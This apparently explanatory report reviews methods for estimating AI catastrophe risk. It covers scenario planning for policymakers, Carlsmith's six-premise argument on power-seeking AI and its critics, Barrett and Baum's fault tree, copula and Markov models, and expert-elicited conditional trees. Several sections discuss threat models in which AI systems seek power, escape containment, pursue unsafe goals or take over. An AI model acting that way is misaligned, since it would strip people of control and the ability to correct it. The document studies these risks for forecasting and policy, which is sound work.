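- **Diplomacy:** a serious incident leads to international cooperation, which produces a stable system of controls or a fragile pause.
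- **Takeoff:** AI automates its own development. Humanity benefits enormously or loses control.

### What the shortcuts assume

A more common method is to choose two uncertainties, take two extremes of each and cross them in a grid. This gives four scenarios and treats the uncertainties as free to vary separately. Suppose fast progress and centralised development each have a probability of 50%, but 90% of the futures with fast progress are centralised. Fast, decentralised progress then has a probability of only 5%, as does slow, centralised progress. A planner who gives all four scenarios equal attention devotes half of it to futures with a combined probability of 10%. That may be sensible if those futures are especially dangerous, but the grid alone doesn't justify it.

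The centre places its finished scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues note in *Advanced AI* (2025) that the axes are imprecise and the positions approximate. This does little harm when the grid is only a reader's guide. The grid would have been a poor way to generate the scenarios, because neither axis covers whether governments cooperate, the main difference between Arms Race and Diplomacy.

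Planners can also group factors that tend to move together and treat them as one. The Plateau scenario combines a technical ceiling with a fall in investment, which is plausible because disappointing results would deter investors. But funding could also collapse in a recession while the technology was still improving, and a government might then want to step in with public money. In Plateau, the same money would buy much less progress. A planner who has merged the two factors can't compare these cases.

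Another shortcut is to pick a few contrasting scenarios from a large set. This assumes that a policy that works in the chosen scenarios will also work in those that fall between them. A government that has planned for no treaty and for a fully enforced one may still be unprepared for a treaty that some countries secretly break.

### Testing policies without probabilities

The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its five scenarios probabilities but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and discuss what might lead to it. The scenarios are mainly for testing policies. For *AI Preparedness*, published in April 2026, seven staff members assessed more than 40 policy options for Europe against all five scenarios. They also scored each option for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and named their ten favourites. They kept 20 options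 that they judged to perform well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with many votes and high confidence.

For a planner who did have probabilities, the expected value of a policy would be

Σ P(scenario | policy) × value of the policy in that scenario,

summed over all the scenarios. A test without probabilities covers only the value in each scenario. It leaves out how likely the scenarios are and also how the policy might change those odds. One of the centre's options is to develop technology for verifying international AI agreements. This would be useful in Diplomacy, but it might also make Diplomacy more likely, and a test that takes the scenario as given misses that benefit.

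The test also treats the policies as independent. The centre admits that its scores don't capture how one option affects the value of another, yet it warns policymakers against choosing only some of the 20 because the options depend on one another. For example, a proposed European research institution for trustworthy AI would need computing power that another option would provide. Twenty options form 190 pairs, too many to study in depth, but the staff could have scored the few dependencies they mention. A government that can afford only five options can't tell from the scores which five work well together.

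### Scenarios as a complement to forecasts

The research organisation Convergence Analysis argues in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (existential risk) that people working on AI governance should use scenarios alongside forecasts. It gives several reasons to doubt forecasts of AI. Experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Few past cases exist from which to estimate how often humanity survives a transformative technology. When AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) debated existential risks for months in a tournament, their views did not converge.

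This evidence is weaker than it looks, because participants who knew more about machine learning might have done better. In the comments, one reader quotes a superforecaster who took part in the tournament and noticed nobody there with substantial expertise in the field. Scenario planners also can't avoid forecasting entirely, since discarding a scenario as implausible amounts to giving it a very low probability.

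The more convincing part of the argument is that scenarios can show which forecasts a planner needs for a decision. Suppose that policy A scores 6 out of 10 in all five of the centre's scenarios, while policy B scores 10 in four of them and 2 in Takeoff. A planner who wants a decent result in every scenario would choose A. If exactly one of the scenarios will come true and Takeoff has probability p, the expected score of B is 10 − 8p, which is higher than 6 whenever p is below 50%. A planner who wants the highest expected score needs to know only whether Takeoff is more likely than not, and doesn't need the probabilities of the other four scenarios.

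Convergence Analysis builds scenarios from *strategic parameters*, a term it takes from the researcher Matthijs Maas. These are features of the world that determine which policies are suitable, such as how soon transformative AI arrives or how hard it is to align. Some are fixed and others can be influenced, and one actor may be able to change a parameter that another has to accept. For example, a small country has little control over whether the US and China reach an agreement, but the American government partly controls it. The two governments would need different scenarios, because a government should treat its own choices as policies to test.

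Parameters can also change one another's importance. Most people worried about AI risk would prefer human-level AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, and would prefer alignment to be easy. But if alignment is easy, earlier AI might be better because its benefits would arrive sooner. Planners who judge each parameter separately miss this. Convergence Analysis cites a study of EU competition law in which Hua and Belfield used parameters that form 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield assessed the law against each parameter separately, which reduced the work to 18 values but left out nearly all such effects. Convergence Analysis thinks planners can usually reason through every combination only if there are no more than about four to six parameters.

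### Whether experts agree on how factors interact

This article claims that scenarios built from expert forecasts can be only as reliable as those forecasts. The discussion of "agreement on dynamics" mentioned earlier took place in the comments, in reply to that claim. The reader who hoped for such agreement suggested, for example, that many experts might accept that human-level AI is plausible within five to ten years if current trends hold and no new paradigm is needed, and that the range is much wider, perhaps 2040 to 2100, if today's language models can't get there.

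Suppose two experts agree that human-level AI has a 70% chance of arriving within ten years if current methods are enough and a 10% chance otherwise. One gives current methods an 80% chance of being enough, and the other gives them 20%. Their overall forecasts are then 58% and 22%. A survey that asked only for the overall forecast would show a large disagreement, even though the experts agree on how the arrival of human-level AI depends on whether current methods are enough.

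The article granted that this was possible in principle, but objected that there were 91 pairs to agree on. It added that the wording of a question might distort conditional forecasts too, though perhaps less than ordinary ones.

Planners need agreement only on the relations that affect their choice of scenarios or policies, which are probably far fewer than the total. But the reader's examples are unusually easy to agree on. If no new paradigm is needed and progress continues, an early date almost follows from those assumptions. Experts would find it much harder to agree on how a treaty affects the chance of an arms race.

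### How the British government linked its uncertainties

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that the office developed for the British government in 2023. For the original set, planners took two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which made 32 combinations. To account for links among the uncertainties, they compared each outcome with every other and discarded combinations that didn't fit together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

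For the 2026 set, the office split a single uncertainty into two, AI adoption and job losses, because wide use of AI doesn't necessarily put people out of work. It also moved limits on computing power and data into "capability" because they affect it more directly.

The scenarios still generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, and none of the five combines very capable AI with low adoption. The office acknowledges that this could happen if access is limited or if laws and organisational habits hold adoption back, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. A department that tests its employment policy against all five scenarios would not learn how the policy performs in that case.

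### Evidence from actual decisions

There is good evidence that officials use these scenarios but little evidence that the scenarios improve their decisions. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used the earlier set to test policies, but doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, a grant application with a final report from July 2026, describes briefings for officials from the European Commission, national governments and international organisations. It claims that the scenarios influenced officials' thinking but doesn't identify a decision that changed because of them.

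The centre's 20 policy options are the most concrete product, but they don't show how much the scenarios contributed. Many of the original 40 options came from an earlier report on Europe's position in AI, and the staff also selected for confidence and popularity. To measure the scenarios' contribution, the centre could ask two groups of officials to rank the 40 options, one after reading the scenarios and the other after reading an ordinary briefing on AI. If the rankings were much the same, the scenarios would have added little to the choice, but if they differed, it would still take years to find out which group had chosen better.

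## Carlsmith's six-step argument and the move from chains to graphs

A forecaster interested in one outcome can follow a single path to it and estimate the probability of each step, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith (2021) used six such steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He needed only six probabilities, whereas specifying the full joint distribution of six events takes 63. But a chain's estimate is too low if the forecaster underestimates how much the early steps raise the chance of the later ones, and it leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips a step. Fault trees and other graphs can include more routes and shared causes, but they require more judgements.

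### The six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they could gain from power over people.

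| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
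| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's reasons for his figures show how the premises depend on one another. He gives premise 4 a fairly high probability because, if premises 2 and 3 are true, developers are probably building systems that are tempting to use and prone to seek power. He leaves a 35% chance that premise 4 is false, partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and prompt some response. For premise 5, he notes that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than the loss of all human power.

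He stresses that the numbers are unstable. When he used low and high estimates for all six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The estimates don't have to be extreme to produce that range, since an average of 46% per premise gives 1% and an average of 86% gives 40%.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the premises. To reach 10% by changing premise 5 alone, he would have had to raise it from 40% to about 78%. He had told one reviewer that he was thinking of revising that premise, because trillion-dollar damage and complete loss of power might be more closely correlated than he had assumed.

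### What one path leaves out

A chain of n premises needs only n probabilities because it stops at the first false premise. Carlsmith's six probabilities therefore cover seven outcomes, one in which all the premises are true and six that differ in which premise is the first to be false. The 35% chance that premise 1 is false covers 32 of the 64 possible scenarios, and the chain doesn't divide it among them.

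Often this does no harm. If humanity doesn't lose power, nobody needs to know whether losing it would be a catastrophe. But APS systems could cause $1 trillion of damage even if safe ones were no harder to build than unsafe ones, for example if a careless developer skipped the tests. The 13.5% in the table leaves out such cases, so a government couldn't use the chain to find the total chance of an accident on this scale.

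Carlsmith's model leaves out whether there is a binding law on AI, so its 65% for premise 4 is an average over futures with and without one. To estimate how much the law would help, a forecaster has to add a branch for it and estimate the premise's probability separately in each case.

### When the steps share a cause

Suppose that six steps lead to a catastrophe and that each is more likely if governments and companies coordinate poorly. There is a 50% chance that they coordinate poorly, in which case each step has a 90% chance of happening. If they coordinate well, each step has a 30% chance. Once we know which case holds, the steps are independent.

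Taken alone, each step has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. A forecaster who multiplies these figures gets

0.6⁶ = 4.7%.

The true probability that all six steps happen is the average over the two cases:

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ = 26.6%.

Nearly all of it comes from the case with poor coordination. The forecaster gets the right answer from a chain if she updates on each step before judging the next, because every step that happens is evidence that coordination is poor:

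| Step | Chance that coordination is poor, given the earlier steps | Chance of this step, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% |
| 6 | almost 100% | 90% |

The probabilities in the last column multiply to 26.6%. If she moves each probability only half as far from 60% as she should, she gets 12%, less than half the right answer, even though all her probabilities after the first step are above 60%.

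Dependence can also lower the chance that all the steps happen. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, all of which would make the next step less likely. If two steps each have a 60% chance but the second falls to 40% once the first has happened, the chance of both is 24%, while multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 36%. Multiplying unconditional probabilities can therefore make a risk look too small or too large, depending on whether shared causes or corrective responses are stronger.

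Another solution is to include the shared cause in the model. The forecaster then gives one probability for poor coordination and two for each step, 13 in all. This is more than the six in a chain but far fewer than 63. She also doesn't have to work out how five earlier steps should have changed her mind, which is difficult, but it is hard to know which shared cause to include.

### The objection to many steps

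Carlsmith used conditional probabilities, so he did not make the mistake that gives 4.7% in the example. The dispute is over whether he updated enough. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, argues that the method tends to give answers that are much too low. He says people who want to seem reasonably uncertain put each step near 50%, so n steps push the result towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that the number of steps influenced that figure more than the evidence did.

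In principle, splitting a claim into more steps doesn't change its probability. If a forecaster divides a 40% step into two equally likely ones, each must have a conditional probability of about 63%. Soares objects that people don't raise their figures enough when they split steps. His own quick estimates put the risk at 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he took the gap as a sign that he hadn't fully corrected for the effect himself.

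Carlsmith had also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. It gives 4.6%, slightly less than the six-premise version. If every step had a probability near 50%, cutting six steps to three would multiply the result by about eight. The similar results are only weak evidence against the objection, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. Giving each version to a different group of forecasters and comparing the results would be more informative.

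Carlsmith also restated the argument in positive terms, as a list of ways in which humanity could avoid the catastrophe. This gives about a 95% chance of avoiding it, which is 100% minus the earlier result. Soares points out that this can't correct the bias, because survival now needs only one of several things to go right. He suggests also breaking survival down into things that must *all* go right. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and competent researchers who take the problem seriously. Soares's illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival.

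As Carlsmith replied, that figure depends on all three conditions being necessary. If humanity is sure to survive when they all hold and has a 50% chance otherwise, its total chance of survival is 22.5% + 0.5 × 77.5%, or about 61%. Anyone who builds a chain towards survival has to consider routes that skip a step, just as Carlsmith does for catastrophe.

Carlsmith also replies more broadly that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and a short argument can hide this. For example, a forecast that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should get a very low probability. If an underlying factor drives several steps, he thinks a good argument should make it a premise. His candidates include a fast takeoff and a general failure of society to respond competently. This seems right, and adding coordination to the example above does the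 same thing. But he had not yet done this for his own six premises, so the size of any error in his 5% estimate remains unknown.

### What the reviewers estimated

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to comment on the argument and give rough probabilities for its premises. Twelve reviewers, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, agreed to have their answers published. Their overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to Soares's 77%. The forecasting company Good Judgment later collected reviews from 21 superforecasters and asked them, among other things, about the bias from multiplying the probabilities of many stages.

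We can learn little about the true risk from so wide a range, but the separate premises help to show where people disagree. For the six-premise version, Soares gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, and his result is about 13 times Carlsmith's. He more than doubled Carlsmith's probabilities for premises 3 and 5, which together account for a factor of about 5.3. He thinks that there is only a narrow band of capability in which an AI could do $1 trillion of damage but not kill everyone, and that society would waste any warning it got. Carlsmith replied that a disaster with tens of millions of deaths could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. They disagree about how society would respond to a serious incident, which we couldn't have seen from a single overall percentage.

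### More than one route

Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the chain, and he doubts such scenarios make up more than half of the total risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%.

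Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that people pay too much attention to one story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. Critics can rightly object that such a detailed story is unlikely, but each part of it has alternatives. An AI might need superhuman ability only in cyberwarfare or biological warfare. It might not have to escape, because a company could release it for profit, or follow its advice so faithfully that the AI was effectively in control. It might also act before it was sure of winning, if it expected a rival AI to act first.

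Sotala lists alternatives under five headings: how large an advantage the AI has, how capable it must be before it turns against people, where its capability comes from, how it gains autonomy and whether there are several AIs. If the second heading has only two options, low and high, the list allows 2 × 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 648 combinations. As with the grids in earlier sections, the number of combinations is not evidence that any of them is likely. Some also lead to smaller disasters than the one Carlsmith considers. Sotala counts ten million deaths as a catastrophe, so a forecaster can't simply add the probabilities of his routes to Carlsmith's 5%.

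When two routes lead to the same outcome, the probability that at least one happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Three routes with a 5% chance each give a combined chance of 15% if no two can happen together, 14.3% if they are independent and only 5% if they always happen together. Adding routes can also create a bias opposite to the one Soares describes. A forecaster who is reluctant to give any imaginable route less than 5% will reach 64% after listing 20 independent ones. She should check whether the routes are really different and whether 5% is justified for each.

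The same issue arises in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) multiplies a series of conditional probabilities and warns that such products can miss parallel routes. It defends its chain by arguing at length that transformative AI by 2043 will almost certainly run on semiconductors powered by electricity, so other routes hardly matter. The same framework gives about 41% for 2100. A long chain therefore doesn't have to produce a tiny number, though this doesn't show whether the estimates for 2043 were too low.

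### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes two kinds of graph from nuclear safety that engineers use to combine different routes to a disaster. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a power cut, and branches according to whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Carlsmith's chain resembles a single branch of an event tree.

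Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree for an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans. Near the top are six conditions, joined by AND because a catastrophe requires all of them:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody builds a "seed AI" that can start the process.
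- Containment fails, so the AI gains enough of an advantage to take over the world.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

So far, this looks much like a chain, but in the layers below, OR gates join alternative routes. For example, a seed AI could come from a new design or from a copy of a human brain. Copying a brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model, so an AND gate joins those three steps.

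If the failures are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate gives 1 minus the probability that none of them happens. For two independent failures with a 50% chance each, an AND gate gives 25% and an OR gate gives 75%.

The gates let the tree describe many routes with few numbers. The tree has seven ways to create a seed AI, six forms of takeoff (three fast and three slow), and two ways for a superintelligence to end up uncontained. Either its developers don't try to contain it, or it escapes. If a takeover requires both a takeoff and a lack of containment, there are 7 × 6 × 2 = 84 routes, even before considering the AI's goals. The tree represents them all with 17 basic events.

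But the result depends on choosing the correct AND and OR gates. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the superintelligence fails. Their next sentence requires both failures, and so does their definition of containment as any measure that stops the AI gaining a decisive advantage. If each failure has a 50% probability and the two are independent, the probability that containment fails is 75% under the first reading and 25% under the second.

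Barrett and Baum don't know which gate to use in another part of the tree, which covers attempts to make an AI's goals safe. Developers could build in four kinds of measure before takeoff and try further measures during takeoff, but nobody knows whether one successful measure would be enough or whether all would have to work. They therefore label the gates "AND/OR?" and suggest giving a probability to each possibility.

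This uncertainty can matter more than the probabilities themselves. Suppose that each of the four built-in measures has a 50% chance of failing, that the measures during takeoff also have a 50% chance of failing as a group, and that all these failures are independent. The chance that the AI ends up with unsafe goals is then:

| Built-in measures | Built-in measures and measures during takeoff | Chance of unsafe goals |
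|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | Either group is enough | 3% |
| One success is enough | Both groups must succeed | 53% |
| All four must succeed | Either group is enough | 47% |
| All four must succeed | Both groups must succeed | 97% |

A more precise estimate for one measure would hardly narrow this range. It would help more to find out how the measures work together.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered many of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. That makes the tree hard to use for practical decisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* likewise says that analyses of catastrophic AI risk in general give little help with ranking safety measures or setting limits on acceptable risk.

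Barrett and Baum's tree does include boxes for interventions such as review boards, with arrows to the events they might influence. This part of the model is an influence diagram, a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions. One review board could affect several kinds of AI project, so uncertainty about whether it will work makes the outcomes of those projects depend on one another. Multiplying the probabilities of those outcomes as if they were independent would repeat the mistake in the coordination example.

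### Mapping disagreements

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (2022) drew a larger graph of the hypotheses that AI risk researchers disagree about. It extended an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Its modules cover analogies and prior beliefs about AI, the routes to high-level machine intelligence, how fast capabilities would then advance, and whether trained systems would develop goals of their own. Other modules cover the effect of safety research and the ways humanity could lose control.

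Two people who disagree about the final risk can use such a map to trace their disagreement back to earlier nodes. A single belief, such as one about the speed of progress, can also affect several later nodes, which Carlsmith's six premises don't show. But the project largely left collecting probabilities from experts for later, and this takes much more work than drawing the map. A yes-or-no node with six direct predecessors needs up to 2⁶ = 64 conditional probabilities, unless someone can justify a simpler rule, such as an AND gate.

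### How dependence changes the largest losses

In all the models so far, an event happens or it doesn't. When failures cause losses of different sizes, dependence between the failures can make very large losses much more common without changing the average loss.

Suppose three parts of a system each have a 5% chance of failing on a given day, and each failure costs $1 million. In one version, the failures are independent. In the other, a shared fault is present on 10% of days and raises each part's chance of failing from 2% to 32%. Each part still fails on 5% of days overall.

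| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily loss | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| At least one failure | 14.3% | 12.1% |
| At least two failures | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| All three fail | 0.01% | 0.33% |

With the shared fault, fewer days have any failure, but all three parts fail on the same day about 26 times as often. An operator who looked only at the average number of failures, or tested each part separately, would notice no difference.

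Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes two standard tools for such problems. A *Markov chain* moves a system between states, such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure, with a fixed probability for each move. A *copula* joins separate probability distributions into a joint one, so a modeller can choose the distribution of each loss separately from how the losses depend on one another. Because there is little data on AI failures, Perrier suggests borrowing distributions from similar technologies, such as older warehouse robots, and adding a small chance of an extreme failure.

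He demonstrates both tools on an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. He compares versions with no AI, with AI in some stages and with AI in all three. The table shows the average result, the level that the result exceeds 5% of the time, and *expected shortfall*, the average of the worst 5% of results.

| Model | Use of AI | Average | Exceeded 5% of the time | Expected shortfall |
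|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Copula | Partial | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| Copula | Full | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.57 | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain | Partial | 40.36 | 127.64 | 165.64 |
| Markov chain | Full | 43.94 | 166.60 | 210.77 |

In the copula model, full use of AI lowers the average and the 5% level but raises expected shortfall by a quarter, so a company that watched only the 5% level would conclude that AI had made it safer.

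Perrier takes the Markov results to show that correlated AI failures can amplify the overall risk, but the results don't isolate the effect of correlation, because the AI versions also change how likely each stage is to fail. The copula versions likewise give individual stages a new chance of extreme failure, which would raise expected shortfall even if the stages were independent.

Another problem is that the copula totals seem to add a forecasting error in percent to picking and delivery times. The average without AI, 12.97, is close to the 13.1 that this sum should give. Because the error can be negative, a forecast that is far too low would reduce the total loss. Much of the fall in the 5% level under full AI may therefore come from the narrower spread that Perrier assumed for forecasting errors.

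He could measure the effect of dependence by keeping each stage's distribution fixed and changing only the correlations. He could also try different copulas. The Gaussian copula he used models the dependence between ordinary variations well, but it makes the most extreme losses almost independent unless the correlation is perfect. It could therefore understate the danger in the case that matters most for AI, where one shared flaw causes severe failures everywhere at once.

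## Conditional trees: asking experts which events would change their minds

Carlsmith chose his six premises himself. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, instead asked experts which events would most change their minds about the risk from AI. It then measured how much forecasters expected to learn from each event. Such an event is called a *crux*, and the distant outcome it bears on is the *ultimate question*, in this case whether AI causes human extinction before 2100. Most of the study covers only how each crux relates to the ultimate question, not how the cruxes relate to one another. One small survey covered some of the relations among cruxes, and its results show why it is wrong to simply multiply the separate estimates.

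### From 24 interviews to sixteen combinations

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts, most of whom had experience in AI safety or governance. The researchers found the experts through their funder and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%. The superforecasters had taken part in the existential risk tournament that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (see the section on policy planning).

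Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability for the ultimate question, which was whether AI would cause the world's population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewer then asked for an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by 2030 and would raise this probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best candidate, gave a new probability for the ultimate question assuming the event had happened, and then did the same for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The result is a *conditional tree*, a simple Bayesian network that leads from nearer events to the ultimate question. McCaslin and colleagues offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

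Most of the ideas were too vague for anyone to say later whether they had happened. One expert described AI taking away many people's control over some administrative area of their lives, as a blacklist might, followed by an inadequate response. The question writers turned this into five measurable conditions, any one of which is enough. For example, AI systems might freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. An important part of the expert's idea, the inadequate response, is missing from the final question.

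The interviews produced 75 questions, some of them very similar, and the researchers narrowed them down in stages:

1. Eight superforecasters spent about one minute on each question. Five colleagues of the researchers, who knew the views of concerned experts well, ranked the questions on the experts' behalf.
2. The researchers chose 13 questions for a longer survey. Eleven came from the interviews, including two picked at random from the low-ranked ones as a check, and two were popular questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The same superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts rated three or six questions each.
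3. A supplementary survey of the superforecasters added two more interview questions and eight more popular ones.
4. Seven of the superforecasters judged every combination of four high-scoring events.

Seventy-five cruxes have 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², possible combinations. The last survey covered the 16 combinations of four cruxes. For each one, the superforecasters gave its probability and the risk of extinction if it came about. That makes 31 free numbers, as many as the joint distribution of five events (the four cruxes and extinction) requires. Rating all 75 cruxes separately takes a manageable 151 numbers, but these don't show how the cruxes in any of the 2,775 pairs depend on each other.

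### Measuring what a forecaster would learn

When a forecaster learns whether a crux C has happened, her probability for the ultimate question U moves from P(U) to either P(U|C) or P(U|not C). McCaslin and colleagues measure the size of each move with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a yes-or-no question, a move from p to q has the size

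D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The *value of information* (VOI) is the average size of the move, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U)).

The most she could possibly learn is the answer to the ultimate question itself. With P(U) = p, that would be worth

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain she is at the start. McCaslin and colleagues report VOI as a percentage of this maximum. Otherwise a forecaster who starts at 0.1% would get tiny scores for every question simply because she is already nearly certain.

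One superforecaster put extinction at 0.1% and the administrative lockout at 0.5%, but would raise extinction to 10% if the lockout happened. With natural logarithms, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The risk without a lockout is (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%)/99.5%, or about 0.05%.
2. The move from 0.1% up to 10% has a size of 0.367. The move down to 0.05% has a size of 0.00015.
3. VOI is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.00198.
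4. The maximum for someone who starts at 0.1% is 0.00791.
5. The score is 0.00198/0.00791, or 25% of the maximum.

This agrees with the score in the study. It is so high because half of this person's total risk lies in futures with a lockout (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). The score depends on the probability of the crux as well as on the size of the update, as these examples for a forecaster who starts at 0.1% show:

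| Probability of the crux | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if it does not | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% | 25% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.099% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 0.057% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

In the second row, the event would still multiply the risk by 100, but it almost certainly won't happen, and she would learn almost nothing from its absence. The event in the third row would only double the risk, but it is fairly likely to happen, so it scores about five times as high.

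This is reasonable for deciding which questions to follow over the next few years. It suits emergency planning less well, because a government may want to know in advance which rare events should alarm it. The Forecasting Research Institute has suggested looking separately for "red and green flags", very unlikely events that would greatly change one side's view.

### Which questions scored highest

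The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts at 16.8%. The two groups also learned from different events. These are their average scores for nine of the questions, as percentages of the maximum:

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is inadequate | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of their money, voting or travel | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
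| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Investment in AI is high but the outlook for safety is poor | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence (from Metaculus) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
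| AI makes large purchases on its own | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 interview questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every popular one.

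The comparison sets a fairly low bar. People forecast on platform questions, such as whether AI can make films or beat humans at football, because they find them interesting, and nobody chose these questions as signs of extinction. Most of the interview questions had also passed a screen for informativeness, while the researchers picked the platform questions mainly for popularity. A harder test would be to let an expert choose the best ten of the 265 platform questions they collected. If those did nearly as well, the interviews would hardly be worth doing.

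The superforecasters tended to find questions about concrete harm most informative, while the experts tended to favor questions about whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI. McCaslin and colleagues don't rule out that this pattern is noise, because so few people took part.

The experts' top question also shows how the wording of one event can obscure a relation among three. "No aligned AGI" comes true if no AI system does well on tests of both general ability and alignment. This could happen because nobody has built AGI or because the world is full of misaligned AGI. If it did happen, the superforecasters would lower their estimate of the risk to 0.8 times its previous level on average, while the experts would raise theirs to 1.5 times. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters were thinking of a world without AGI. Whether the event raises or lowers the risk depends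 on a third event, the arrival of AGI, which the question doesn't separate out.

The lockout question has a similar problem. Will Aldred, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, asked why the experts thought a lockout would raise the risk, since such a warning might prompt governments and companies to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question and that those experts might not expect this kind of harm to provoke a strong response. In another of its projects, concerned participants said that a series of escalating disasters would *lower* their estimate, mostly for Aldred's reason. The expert who first proposed the lockout had included an inadequate response as part of the event, which would have made the direction of the effect much clearer. Without that condition, forecasters have to average over futures in which society reacts well or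 badly.

### How much depends on one person

Most of the lockout's high score comes from the forecaster in the worked example. Without that forecaster, the average score among the other seven superforecasters drops from 3.55% of the maximum to about 0.5%. The question about a million deaths also ranks at the top because of one person's strong opinion.

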